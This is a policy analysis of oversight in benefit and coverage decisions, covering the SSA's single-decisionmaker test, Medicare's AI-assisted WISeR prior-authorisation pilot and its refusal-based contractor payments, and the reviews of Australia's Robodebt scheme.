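Ten offices began the test in 1999 as part of a "prototype" that also removed reconsideration, the first stage of appeal, in which someone new looks at the claim. Another ten joined later that year but kept reconsideration. This second group is easier to compare with the rest of the country because it differed in only one major step.

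For the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Single Decisionmaker Model* (2013), inspectors examined 3,900 claims that state agencies had decided in 2011. They chose 3,300 claims for back disorders, the most common diagnosis, and 600 for conditions of the kidneys, urinary tract or reproductive organs. The results for back disorders were:

| | Test without reconsideration | Test with reconsideration | No test |
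|---|---|---|---|
| Average days to first decision | 77 | 71 | 100 |
| Approved at first decision | 34% | 25% | 31% |
| Approved after appeals | 61% | 52% | 57% |

Offices in the test decided back claims 26 days sooner on average. The difference was 38 days for claims that an examiner decided without a consultant's signature, but those were probably easier to begin with. For the smaller group of claims, the overall difference was 11 days.

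The inspectors did not control for age, other illnesses, or which office had handled the claim. SSA's quality office did adjust for the impairment and the office, and estimated in 2013 that using the test nationwide would save about 11 days per claim. That is probably the better estimate of how much time waiting for a consultant adds. Eleven days matters to a claimant without an income, but it is far less than the 38-day difference in the raw comparison.

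The evidence on cost is weaker. Test offices reported lower administrative costs because consultants did not take part in every claim. The Advisory Board compared time, accuracy and approval rates, but gave no cost per claim.

### Whether consultants made decisions more accurate

In 2010, SSA's quality office found that consultants had no significant effect on accuracy as the agency measures it, and in 2013 it found slightly fewer errors in claims decided without them. In fiscal year 2011, accuracy ranged from 95.4% to 99.2% in the test offices, compared with 97.6% nationally.

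Each office had its own way of deciding which claims an examiner could handle alone. If offices gave these claims to their best examiners, or let examiners decide only the clearest claims alone, accuracy would look good for reasons unrelated to the missing doctor's signature. The 2013 study also did not control for how long examiners had been in the job. The results therefore do not show that the doctors were useless or that they caused errors.

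The measure was also lenient, because a decision counted as inaccurate only if the quality reviewer disagreed with its basis and the mistake changed the outcome. The Social Security Advisory Board urged caution for this reason and cited an example from a later stage of the process. While SSA's quality office was reporting similarly high accuracy for judges' decisions, the agency's Appeals Council was sending back or correcting roughly 20% to 25% of the favourable decisions it reviewed.

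Differences between states are also hard to interpret. Each quarter, the quality office reviewed 70 approvals and 70 refusals per state, or 560 decisions a year. If 97.6% of a state's decisions are accurate, a simple random sample of 560 would contain about 13 errors, but anything from 7 to 20 would be unsurprising. That is an accuracy rate of about 96.4% to 98.8%, a range that includes most of the test offices.

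In offices outside the test, where a consultant normally had to take part, 760 of the 1,100 back claims were refused at the first decision. By July 2013, 242 of those 760 (32%) had succeeded at reconsideration or before a judge. In the test offices that kept reconsideration, 238 of 824 refused claims (29%) had succeeded in the same way. These figures show no sign that a consultant's signature made a refusal less likely to be overturned.

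This doesn't mean that nearly a third of refusals were wrong when the state agency made them, because a judge decides afresh, often with new evidence, and a claimant's condition can get worse in the meantime. Many people also never appeal. The test offices still used consultants for some claims, which reduces the contrast between the two groups.

SSA could have run a much more direct test by recording the examiner's opinion before the consultant saw the file, then having independent specialists examine the cases where the two disagreed. This would have shown how many errors consultants corrected and how many they introduced. SSA could also have randomly assigned similar claims within each office to either an examiner alone or an examiner with a consultant. The Advisory Board found little indication that SSA had ever set up a research design that could answer the question. After 16 years of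 testing, the Board couldn't recommend keeping, ending or changing the scheme.

An examiner might discuss a case informally with a medical consultant and then decide it alone, and SSA's systems did not require her to record the conversation. Doctors therefore probably advised on some of the claims recorded as decided without one. If so, the comparison underestimates what doctors contribute.

The consultant's signature also matters on appeal. A judge can treat an assessment signed by a consultant as medical opinion evidence, whereas an examiner's assessment carries no evidentiary weight. This gives the judge more evidence to consider, but the consultant's opinion may be the strongest evidence against a claimant appealing a refusal.

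### Why Congress brought the consultants back

The studies' findings on approvals also differed. SSA's quality office estimated in 2013 that extending the test nationwide would raise the approval rate by about 0.9% in both programmes, or about 14,000 additional SSDI cases and 4,000 SSI cases, after allowing for people who would have won on appeal anyway. In the inspectors' sample, however, test offices that kept reconsideration approved fewer claims than offices outside the test. The quality office's method was better because it adjusted for differences between offices. The adjustment was necessary because, as the table shows, one group of test offices approved more back claims than the rest of the country and the other approved fewer.

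A small change in approvals has a large effect on spending because people can receive disability benefits for many years. SSA's chief actuary used the agency's studies to estimate that ending the test gradually would save about $3 billion in Social Security benefits and $700 million in SSI from 2015 to 2023.

Section 832 of the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 then ended the test. SSA must make every reasonable effort to have a qualified physician complete the medical review for physical impairments, and a qualified psychiatrist or psychologist for mental impairments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security and Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) Provisions* (2015). Anna's claim would need both kinds of review. The physician would not have to be a rheumatologist, however, and might have little experience of her illness.

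The budget helps explain why Congress acted while the evidence was still unclear. The disability trust fund was due to run out in late 2016, and the bill moved payroll tax revenue into it from the retirement fund. A House of Representatives rule restricted such transfers, but the House could waive it if a bill improved the combined finances of both funds. In a letter to the Speaker, the Social Security Administration (2015) projected that section 832, which required medical sign-off, would reduce the 75-year deficit by 0.02% of taxable payroll. The whole Social Security part of the bill would reduce it by 0.04%, so medical sign-off accounted for about half of the projected improvement.

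According to the letter, 0.01% of payroll is about $42 billion in present value, which makes section 832 worth roughly $84 billion over 75 years. Because the percentage is rounded, the actual figure could be anywhere from about $63 billion to $105 billion. These estimates make it likely that money mattered at least as much as the quality of decisions, though they don't prove what individual legislators wanted.

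The projected saving may also not be a gain, because it consists of benefits that SSA would otherwise have paid, and the letter does not specify whether the claimants were entitled to them. If consultants stopped weak claims that the quality reviews had missed, the saving is a gain. But if the examiners' additional approvals were correct, as SSA's 2010 study suggested, some of the saving comes from denying benefits to disabled people. The Advisory Board had asked SSA to find out which explanation was right before deciding on the future of the test. Congress passed the act about five months later, while the question was still unanswered.

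The delay attracted less attention. Social Security News (2015), a specialist blog, expected the change to slow decisions modestly, which fits the quality office's estimate of 11 days. SSA had planned to finish by the end of 2018 and stopped the test on 1 October, according to the Social Security Administration's *Modifications to the Disability Determination Procedures* (2018). The notice gives no results on delay, cost or accuracy. The backlog of initial claims later grew to more than 1.26 million in June 2024, but the pandemic and many other changes make that number weak evidence about the consultants' effect.

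### Federal reviews and AI tools in 2026

SSA must also periodically check whether people who already receive benefits are still disabled. State agencies used to handle the medical part of these continuing disability reviews. In 2026, according to Financial Express' *How will Social Security's new disability benefit review changes affect millions?*, SSA announced that its own Disability Case Review unit would take them over. SSA expects the change to make decisions more consistent, clarify accountability and reduce improper payments. State agencies would have more time for new claims and reconsiderations.

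The backlog of new claims had already fallen to about 831,000 by February 2026, so the move cannot explain that drop. Whether it reduces the backlog further depends partly on how many examiners and consultants the states keep after the reviews end.

Before the move, a state agency assessed whether someone was still disabled, and federal staff could check its work from outside. Now SSA is responsible for both the assessment and the quality checks. A single unit may well be more consistent than dozens of state agencies with their own habits, but a mistaken instruction could also affect the whole country at once, much as the email about single blood pressure readings affected VA's project.

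Financial Express mentions no change to the medical qualifications that these reviews require. Unlike a wrong denial of a new claim, a wrong decision in these reviews takes away income the person already lives on. If SSA judges the new unit mainly by how many improper payments it prevents, the agency could overlook people who wrongly lose their benefits.

The older studies compared examiners with and without consultants, or measured what happened after a model had sorted claims into a faster queue. None tested whether reviewers notice when a computer's summary leaves out a specialist's report, so they cannot show how well people would check an AI tool that reads medical files or proposes findings.

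Section 832 would require a physician or psychologist to complete the review even if an examiner used such a tool. But as the Congressional Research Service describes it, the section does not specify how much of the original record that person must read, so a consultant could sign the decision in Anna's case after reading only the tool's summary.

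## Private contractors reviewing US Medicare requests

Congress wanted a physician or psychologist to complete the medical review of Social Security disability claims. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have a disability, now requires a clinician to review certain treatment requests before it refuses coverage in advance. But this clinician works for a private company that earns money only if the refusal stands.

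In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing the use of private contractors to review treatment requests in six states. It calls the test the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The contractors screen requests with AI, which is allowed to approve a treatment by itself but not to refuse one.

### Which treatments need approval

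In prior authorisation, a doctor or clinic asks the insurer before a treatment whether it will pay. Private insurers routinely require this. Original Medicare, the part the government runs directly, had limited it to a few items, such as repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026) lists the 13 groups of treatments that WISeR adds. They include epidural steroid injections for pain, fusion of vertebrae in the neck, keyhole surgery on arthritic knees, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS picked treatments that are usually elective, have public coverage criteria, and are common or expensive enough for savings to matter. WISeR does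 not change what Medicare covers.

CMS has good reason to check for fraud and unnecessary treatment. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years and that the health department's inspector general warned of fraud. Original Medicare also pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for doing more. Unnecessary operations waste money and can injure patients.

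Each state in the test has one contractor: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. The test is scheduled to run until the end of 2031.

### From the surgeon's request to the answer

Ruth, an invented patient in New Jersey, is 74 and has neck pain and numb fingers. Her surgeon wants to fuse two of her vertebrae. His office sends the request and her records to Genzeon, either directly or through the regional firm that processes Medicare claims. Genzeon first checks administrative details such as Ruth's Medicare number. If these details are wrong, it dismisses the request without considering whether she needs the operation.

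Software then compares her records with the coverage criteria. The companies have published little about how their products do this. Genzeon uses fixed-rule bots for intake and AI to summarise the records, compare them with clinical guidelines and sort cases by complexity, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*. Humata Health claims its software approves clear cases immediately and sends all others to a clinician.

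If everything matches, the contractor can approve the operation without anyone reading the file. The approval is valid for 120 days but provisional, because Medicare can still reject the bill if the surgeon fills it in wrongly. If the surgeon forgot to include the notes on Ruth's earlier treatment, a clinician has to look at the request before the contractor refuses it. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

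After a refusal, the surgeon can add the notes and resubmit the request any number of times. He can also ask to discuss it with one of the contractor's clinicians, which CMS calls a peer-to-peer review. This gives the reviewer information from someone who has examined the patient, which few reviewers in the earlier cases had. However, the reviewer still works for the company that first refused the request.

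The surgeon cannot appeal the refusal itself. To get a formal appeal, he has to operate, bill Medicare, and appeal the denial that follows. He must also warn Ruth beforehand that Medicare will probably not pay. Few people will take that risk with an expensive operation, so appeals will probably uncover only a small share of wrong refusals.

Surgeons may also skip prior authorisation. The contractor then reviews the case after the operation but before Medicare pays, and the surgeon has 45 days to send the records. If the contractor refuses at this stage, Medicare does not pay the surgeon for the operation Ruth has already had.

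### Which clinician has to check a refusal

Every refusal requires a medical review by an "appropriately licensed" clinician or clinical reviewer, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. In its call for applications, CMS also asked for clinical expertise relevant to the treatment. Neither document names a licence or specialty that every reviewer must have, so it is unclear whether a nurse could confirm the first refusal of Ruth's operation.

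The requirements become more specific if her surgeon persists. CMS gives the example of a board-certified orthopaedic surgeon reviewing resubmissions for knee arthroscopy. For a peer-to-peer review, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires specialty expertise in the condition. This is stricter than the Social Security rule, which would allow a physician with little experience of arthritis to assess Anna's. But a patient whose doctor accepts the first refusal might never get a specialist's opinion.

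The rules are also unclear about incomplete requests. The Participant Guide requires a clinician to confirm that a request fails the coverage criteria before the contractor refuses it. The guide also allows contractors to refuse requests that contain technical errors or are "otherwise insufficient", but it does not repeat the clinician requirement for these refusals. The Payment Methodology makes no such exception. Ruth's missing notes could count as a technical error or as a medical reason, and the guide clearly requires a clinician only for the second.

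WISeR requires a clinician only for refusals, similar to the Social Security rule that let examiners approve, but not refuse, the strongest claims on their own. WISeR differs in how the government pays for the review.

### What one refusal earns

CMS calculates the contractor's payment for a refused request as follows:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount that Medicare recently paid in the state for visits that included the treatment. It excludes the patient's share of the cost but includes many other services billed for the same day. The discount is the share of these claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the contractor does not profit from savings Medicare would have made anyway. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%. The contractors' share is officially 25%, higher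 than the earlier figure of up to 20% given by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation.

Suppose the benchmark for Ruth's operation is $10,000 and the discount is 3%, the figure CMS used as an example. If the contractor does not approve the operation, the averted spending is $9,700. The contractor receives a quarter of that, or $2,425, if its quality score is good, and about $2,183 with the lowest multiplier. If it approves the operation, it receives nothing and still has to pay for its own review.

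The payment also depends on what happens after the refusal:

| After the first refusal | Contractor's payment at full quality |
|---|---|
| The surgeon gives up | $2,425 |
| He resubmits twice within 120 days and fails both times | $2,425 in total |
| He resubmits within 120 days and succeeds | $0 |
| He operates and wins an appeal | $0, and CMS takes back any payment already made |
| He makes a new request after 120 days and succeeds | $2,425 |
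| He makes a new request after 120 days and fails | $4,850 in total |

CMS lists among its safeguards that a contractor is paid only once per patient and treatment, but under the Participant Guide this limit lasts only 120 days. After that, the same request counts as new. If Ruth's surgeon gives up in January and gets approval in June, the contractor apparently keeps its $2,425 even though it only delayed the operation, which Medicare would then also pay for.

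CMS settles the contractor's payments for each quarter at least 120 days after the quarter ends. If the contractor refuses Ruth's operation on 20 January 2026, her surgeon has until about 20 May to get the refusal overturned by resubmitting the request, and CMS settles that quarter's payments in late July or later. It can pay half of the projected amount in advance, before it knows the contractor's quality score.

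### How strongly the penalties deter

CMS argues that contractors have good reasons not to refuse requests wrongly. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists the clinician's review, audits, lower payments for inaccurate decisions and possible termination. Contractors also have to pay for reviewing every resubmission.

The cost of resubmissions encourages a contractor to get the first decision right, but it may be too low to outweigh the payment. Suppose a contractor wrongly refuses 100 operations like Ruth's, and 70 of the surgeons succeed when they resubmit. The other 30 refusals earn the contractor $72,750, or about $728 per wrongful refusal across all 100. The contractor profits if the additional reviews and phone calls cost less than $728 per refusal, which seems likely.

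The quality multiplier applies to all of the contractor's payments for the quarter, which makes it a stronger deterrent. A contractor with 1,000 such payments would lose $242,500 by falling from the highest multiplier to the lowest. But it could make up the loss with 112 additional refusals, since 1,112 payments at 90% are worth slightly more than 1,000 at 100%. Even if those refusals were wrong, the contractor would earn slightly more despite the penalty, as long as nobody overturned them.

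The multiplier also changes in large steps. A contractor with 85% of the available quality points gets the full payment, and a contractor with 10% loses no more than a contractor with 59%. The score covers accuracy and other measures, such as timeliness.

Termination is probably the main deterrent, because it could cost a contractor years of income. Its effect depends on whether CMS audits enough refusals to find the wrong ones and is willing to replace a company in the middle of a test. The payment formula gives contractors a financial reason to refuse doubtful requests, whereas a publicly employed reviewer on a fixed salary has no such reason. This does not prove that contractors refuse treatments for money. Their clinicians have professional duties, and the companies need the trust of their other clients.

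The way contractors are paid may also influence which doctors remain under review. CMS planned to exempt doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved. Contractors can't earn anything from an exempt doctor's requests, but their decisions determine who qualifies. A doctor who submits ten requests would not qualify if two were refused.

### What the released records contain

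EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about WISeR. Writing about the first 1,000 or so pages, EFF argues that the quality scores are a weak safeguard because a low score reduces payments by only 5–10%, a figure that matches the Participant Guide. The calculation above suggests that EFF is largely right, though the figure leaves out termination and the other sanctions.

EFF also reports that two contractors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. The first figure is hard to interpret without the total number of requests. It seems high given that about 18,600 people in Washington State used the affected treatments in all of 2024, according to Senator Cantwell's office. But this comparison is rough, because the refusals cover two companies and one patient can account for several requests.

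Virtix's refusal rate is more informative, because a doctor in Washington was more likely to get a refusal than an approval. The rate doesn't show that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose these treatments on suspicion of waste, and doctors who were new to the process may have left out documents. A blind reassessment by specialists could show how many refusals were wrong, but EFF's list of the released records mentions audit procedures and no audit results.

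The evidence of delays is clearer because the three-day target makes them easy to measure. Contractors missed it for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Virtix Health (2026) acknowledged "real friction" for doctors in Washington. CBS News reports that a 65-year-old rancher in Oklahoma, who regularly drove two and a half hours for a spinal injection, had to make the round trip twice because he learned on arrival that he needed approval.

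CMS also requires contractors to explain refusals in detail. Yet in Cantwell's report, a Washington health system says physicians have complained about refusals "with no explanation".

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it had not fully tested its software for Ohio, which still lacked some functions. It therefore planned to approve every request until the software was complete. This was probably safer for patients than refusing requests with untested software, but it meant that requests in Ohio would at first get no real review.

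### Two readings of 62% and 84%

The most widely quoted approval rates come from Texas. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing a Washington Post service, reports that roughly 62% of requests there were approved on first submission and that the rate rose to 84% after physician review at Cohere. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62% as federal and company officials' estimate of how often a doctor's first try succeeded. The AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine, relying on EFF's legal complaint, describes the two figures as approvals "initially" and "after human review".

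These descriptions sound similar but could refer to quite different processes. Of every 100 requests, 62 succeeded at the first stage, 22 succeeded at the second, and the other 16 did not succeed.

If the first stage was the software alone, Cohere's clinicians approved 22 of the 38 requests that the software had not, or 58%. This would be encouraging evidence that they did not simply reject whatever the software had not approved. The doctor would have heard only the final decision, so 84% of requests would have succeeded at the first attempt.

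But if the first stage was Cohere's complete answer, doctors initially received refusals for 38% of their requests, and more than half of those refusals were reversed on a second review. Many patients would then have waited for treatment that Medicare covered all along.

The phrases "first submission" and "first try" support the second reading, while "after human review" supports the first. In the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, a Cohere spokesperson said the company approved most online requests in real time, which fits either reading. The published accounts do not show which reading is correct, so they do not support citing the 62% as the share of patients whom AI approved, or the 38% as the share it refused.

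Under both readings, about 16% of requests in Texas remained unapproved. PYMNTS compares the Texas rates with an approval rate of more than 92% found by KFF, a health policy organisation. Some of the difference is expected, because WISeR targets treatments that CMS considers prone to waste. The difference between Texas and Washington is harder to explain, because coverage criteria probably don't vary enough by region for one contractor to approve 84% of requests and another less than half. Differences in how the companies review requests, or in how well their systems worked in the first months, seem more likely causes.

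### Fewer procedures after six months

In October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first results on use of the treatments in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises the study. The study compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, using data from about 2,200 hospitals and 49,300 clinics.

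This is a difference-in-differences design. Suppose monthly injections fall from 700 to 560 in a WISeR state and from 700 to 665 in a similar state without WISeR. The estimated effect of WISeR is the 140 fewer injections in the first state minus the 35 fewer in the second, which is 105, or 15% of the original number. This method assumes that injections would have changed by the same amount in both states without the programme.

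Neprash and Barnett compared 2024 and 2025 with the first six months of 2026. Visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 109.6 a month, or 15.0%, in WISeR states relative to other states. Visits for the other treatments fell by 56.3 a month, or 19.5%. Together, the two results imply an overall drop of about 16%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* gives the overall drop as about 20%, which fits only the treatments other than injections.

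TechTarget also reports that the researchers found no significant change in services that did not need authorisation. This makes it less likely that people in the six states were using less healthcare overall, so the programme probably caused most of the reduction.

The study counts treatments but does not assess whether each patient needed one. When an injection is missing from the data, a clinician may have rightly or wrongly refused it, a doctor may never have requested it because the paperwork took too long, or the patient may have received it in July, after the study ended. These cases look the same in the data. Neprash said the key question was still "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

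The early problems could have distorted the result in either direction. Long queues would make the reduction larger than the contractors' decisions alone would have caused. If Innovaccer approved everything at first, as it had planned, the reduction in Ohio would be smaller than a working review would have caused.

Better evidence would come from following patients whose requests contractors refused. CMS plans to monitor outcomes such as emergency visits, unplanned hospital admissions, deaths and new prescriptions for pain medication. Its strongest argument so far is an evaluation of prior authorisation for non-emergency ambulance trips, which found no increase in emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths. But CMS calls WISeR's payment method novel, so the ambulance evaluation can't show what happens when reviewers receive a share of the savings.

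### Corrective action and the fight in Congress

Within three months of the launch, CMS had demanded information or corrective action plans from at least four of the six contractors, according to TechTarget. CMS required a corrective action plan from Virtix, a fairly mild sanction, since it can also withhold payments or remove a contractor from the programme. In late June, Virtix was still the contractor in Washington, where CMS planned to start exempting doctors on 6 July.

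CMS's demands to the four companies were about late answers, technical failures and poor communication. They show that CMS was watching the contractors and reacted quickly to problems it could see in status reports and complaints. A wrong medical judgment is harder to spot, because the resulting refusal can still be on time and politely worded.

OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress, including some from Washington state, want to repeal the programme. In May 2026, Congress's audit office found that WISeR counts as a "rule" that CMS should have submitted to Congress before launching it. Members of both chambers have introduced resolutions against it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules.

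The House Appropriations Committee also approved a provision that would block WISeR's funding for the 2027 fiscal year. *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026), a law firm's analysis published in National Law Review on 29 June, predicted that the Senate would remove the provision. At that time, the full House had not voted on the spending bill and no court had suspended the programme. *What WISeR Means For Healthcare Providers, Patients And Policymakers* (2026), a Legal 500 podcast transcript posted on 4 November, still describes the programme as operating in six states and under scrutiny in Congress.

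## Outside review of Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, used a fixed rule, not machine learning. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and recovered more than A$750 million from over 380,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Tribunal members, the national ombudsman, outside lawyers and a consultancy examined the scheme during those years and together found most of its faults. The government kept it running for more than two and a half years after a tribunal first ruled against it.

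### A year's earnings divided by 26

People on Australian benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because the benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, the Department of Human Services (DHS) used software that spread the yearly income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

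Dan, a hypothetical warehouse worker, earned A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year. He then lost his job and spent the second half on benefit, truthfully reporting A$0 each fortnight. The software divided A$13,000 by 26 and treated him as having earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year. He had actually earned A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13.

Dan now appeared to have under-reported his income by A$6,500. If his benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar he earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rate), he would owe A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. DHS asked people in his position to prove they had not under-reported, and demanded the money if they did not. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some of them needed payslips at least five years old.

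The arithmetic is correct, and a reviewer who checked only the calculation would have approved Dan's debt. The professional question was whether, in law, an average can prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that averaging as DHS used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act.

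### What compliance officers stopped checking

Before the online system, compliance officers handled suspected overpayments manually. They could legally require employers to provide fortnightly figures, but did not always do so. In October 2015, DHS manually raised a debt of A$9,342 by averaging the income of someone who had worked for eight employers, without requiring figures from any of them.

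The online system made this shortcut the normal method. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes the ombudsman's conclusion that the project shifted complex fact finding and data entry from the department to the individual. Dan would have to work out what his employer had paid him each fortnight and type it in. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* describes a related change in the quality of information DHS was prepared to base its decisions on.

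DHS expected to save about A$1 billion from 866,857 interventions, or roughly A$1,150 each. It could plan for so many only because averaging and the online process meant officers no longer had to make most of the enquiries.

In 2014 the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, obtained legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. A DSS manager emailed DHS that his department did not support the proposal because it was inaccurate and probably unlawful, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Yet the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not disclose the planned use of averaging, the Law Society Journal reports. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DHS manager had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the proposal.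 Officials in both departments had therefore known of the legal problem for about two years before any outsider looked at the scheme.

### Tribunal members who ruled on one debt at a time

A person who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its members reconsidered the individual decision and could rule on both the law and the facts, which made them the most competent of the early reviewers. Terry Carney, a law professor who had worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, gave his first ruling against averaging in March 2017.

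He reasoned that the department has to prove a debt, and that a welfare recipient has no duty to disprove it by supplying payslips. He considered an average too weak as evidence, particularly if the person's work was irregular. In September 2017 he applied this reasoning to the A$9,342 debt and found "insufficient evidence to establish an overpayment debt or its size". DHS could have used its powers over employers to obtain the missing evidence.

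His first ruling had already found the averaging system itself unlawful, as The Canberra Times reports, and he repeatedly ruled that robodebts could not be legally enforced. But each ruling settled only one debt, so Dan could have won his case and no longer owed the A$2,600 while DHS went on averaging other people's income.

An appeal by DHS could have produced a ruling with wider effect. Carney expected DHS to appeal, because it usually "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake, according to The New Daily (2023). But DHS never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unlawful. It thus avoided the risk of a more visible defeat at a higher level, and could treat each loss as a problem with one person's evidence.

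The head of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling. The New Daily (2023) reports that she told the Royal Commission her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 per person. No single manager could read them all, but a branch of that size could have sorted them and passed on the few that questioned a national scheme.

Carney's September ruling did reach the new DHS secretary, Renee Leon, who asked for a copy in early 2018 and wanted to know whether DHS had made an error. On 6 March its chief counsel, Annette Musolino, replied that it had not and that averaging was "defensible and reasonable". DHS lawyers had drafted the reply, which argued, among other things, that the ombudsman had not found the practice unlawful. The Royal Commission accused Musolino of dishonestly overstating the legal case, but the National Anti-Corruption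 Commission concluded that she had not acted corruptly. She told its investigators that she had believed her advice was correct.

### What the ombudsman was shown

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates how federal departments treat the public and can recommend changes, but cannot cancel a debt. After many complaints, acting ombudsman Richard Glenn opened an investigation in January 2017 and published his report on 10 April. The report dealt mainly with how DHS had introduced and run the system.

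He needed the departments' legal advice to judge whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission found that two senior DSS officials did not mention the 2014 advice when they met his staff in January. When his office asked for legal advice in February, DSS sent a new document that merged the 2014 advice with 2017 text more favourable to averaging, and explained the contradiction by claiming that DHS had since changed its plan.

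There had been no such change. The instructions to the lawyers who wrote the 2014 advice would have made this clear, but DSS withheld them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Inquiry into Oversight Legislation Amendment Bill 2024* quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that the merged text "was as dishonest a document as the Commission has seen". In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of the two officials, Serena Wilson, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the ombudsman, and it cleared the other.

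The deception only partly explains the result. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Glenn doubted the advice anyway, and that he said in 2023 he should have referred the department to a tribunal. A draft of his report raised questions about legality that the published version left out.

He did publish criticism of the system's usability, transparency, planning and testing. He also wrote that it was "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). This is true if someone enters the right amount for every fortnight. For a person like Dan, who did not manage to do so, the system did the calculation correctly but used incorrect figures.

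DHS resumed the scheme after improving its letters and agreeing to use its powers to get evidence from banks and employers in certain circumstances. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission concluded the investigation "did more harm than good", because the scheme's defenders could use it to deflect criticism. In her 2018 advice, for example, Musolino used the investigation's report, which avoided the legal question, to play down a tribunal ruling that had answered it.

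### Outside lawyers

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave DSS draft advice that averaging did not comply with the legislation. Its lawyers were competent to judge the question and addressed it directly, but DSS left the advice in draft. A department can say that draft advice is not its settled legal position, so unwelcome advice has little effect until someone asks the firm to finish it.

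The government found it harder to disregard the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser after the Attorney-General. In September 2019 he advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law, the same conclusion Carney had reached in his ruling of March 2017. Two months later the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. It was also facing court action by then, so his advice may not have been the only reason.

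### The consultancy and its client

On 31 January 2017, DHS secretary Kathryn Campbell phoned a partner at the large consultancy PwC and asked for an outside review of the scheme's processes. The fee was A$853,859 before tax. PwC's team worked inside the department, close to the managers in charge, and had far better access to data and staff than Glenn or the tribunal.

The review covered much less than PwC had access to. At the department's request, PwC replaced references to "individual debt" in its proposal with "customer compliance". PwC partner Shane West later explained that the review was not meant to cover debt collection. One phase of the proposal included a question about the legal basis of DHS's compliance rules, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the work did not include examining whether averaging calculated debts accurately. West had told colleagues that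 they might need someone with a legal perspective, but his example was the use of Medicare data, not averaging.

Within a few weeks the work had shifted towards helping DHS meet its savings target. PwC helped develop criteria for identifying people more likely to have a debt, and prepared a presentation for the minister. The deputy secretary in charge, Malisa Golightly, edited the slides in detail. At 10:30 one evening she asked the consultants to add, if they agreed, that an online system was the right approach, since the media had questioned it. PwC agreed 13 minutes later. She said the team had already expressed this view in discussions, so the request was not necessarily improper. But West later asked colleagues whether they were selling her message or presenting their own analysis.

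By the end of May PwC had a 106-page draft that described the policy's intent as sound but called for redesigning the implementation and revising the expected savings. The Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt* records a minister's later summary of the draft, which mentions an error rate of at least 27%.

PwC never delivered this report, but DHS asked for the final invoice in early June and paid it. DHS had already given the firm a second order for work on implementation. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had told PwC not to hand over the report, in order to hide the scheme's illegality from the ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no written record at DHS or PwC of why the report was not delivered, and cleared her of corrupt conduct.

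Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, said that West's account of how a presentation came to replace the report "challenges credulity", according to InDaily (2023). PwC promised to repay the fee after her inquiry, Crikey (2023) reports. Unlike Medicare's contractors, PwC had no share in the savings, but its client could order more work.

### Why the reviews did not add up

| Reviewer | Question | Able to judge legality? | What became of the findings |
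|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal members | Does this person owe this debt? | Yes, in each case | DHS accepted the individual losses and did not appeal |
| Ombudsman | Has DHS run the system properly? | Partly, and he could have sought a tribunal's view | He left his legal doubts out of the published report |
| Clayton Utz | Is averaging lawful? | Yes | DSS left the advice in draft |
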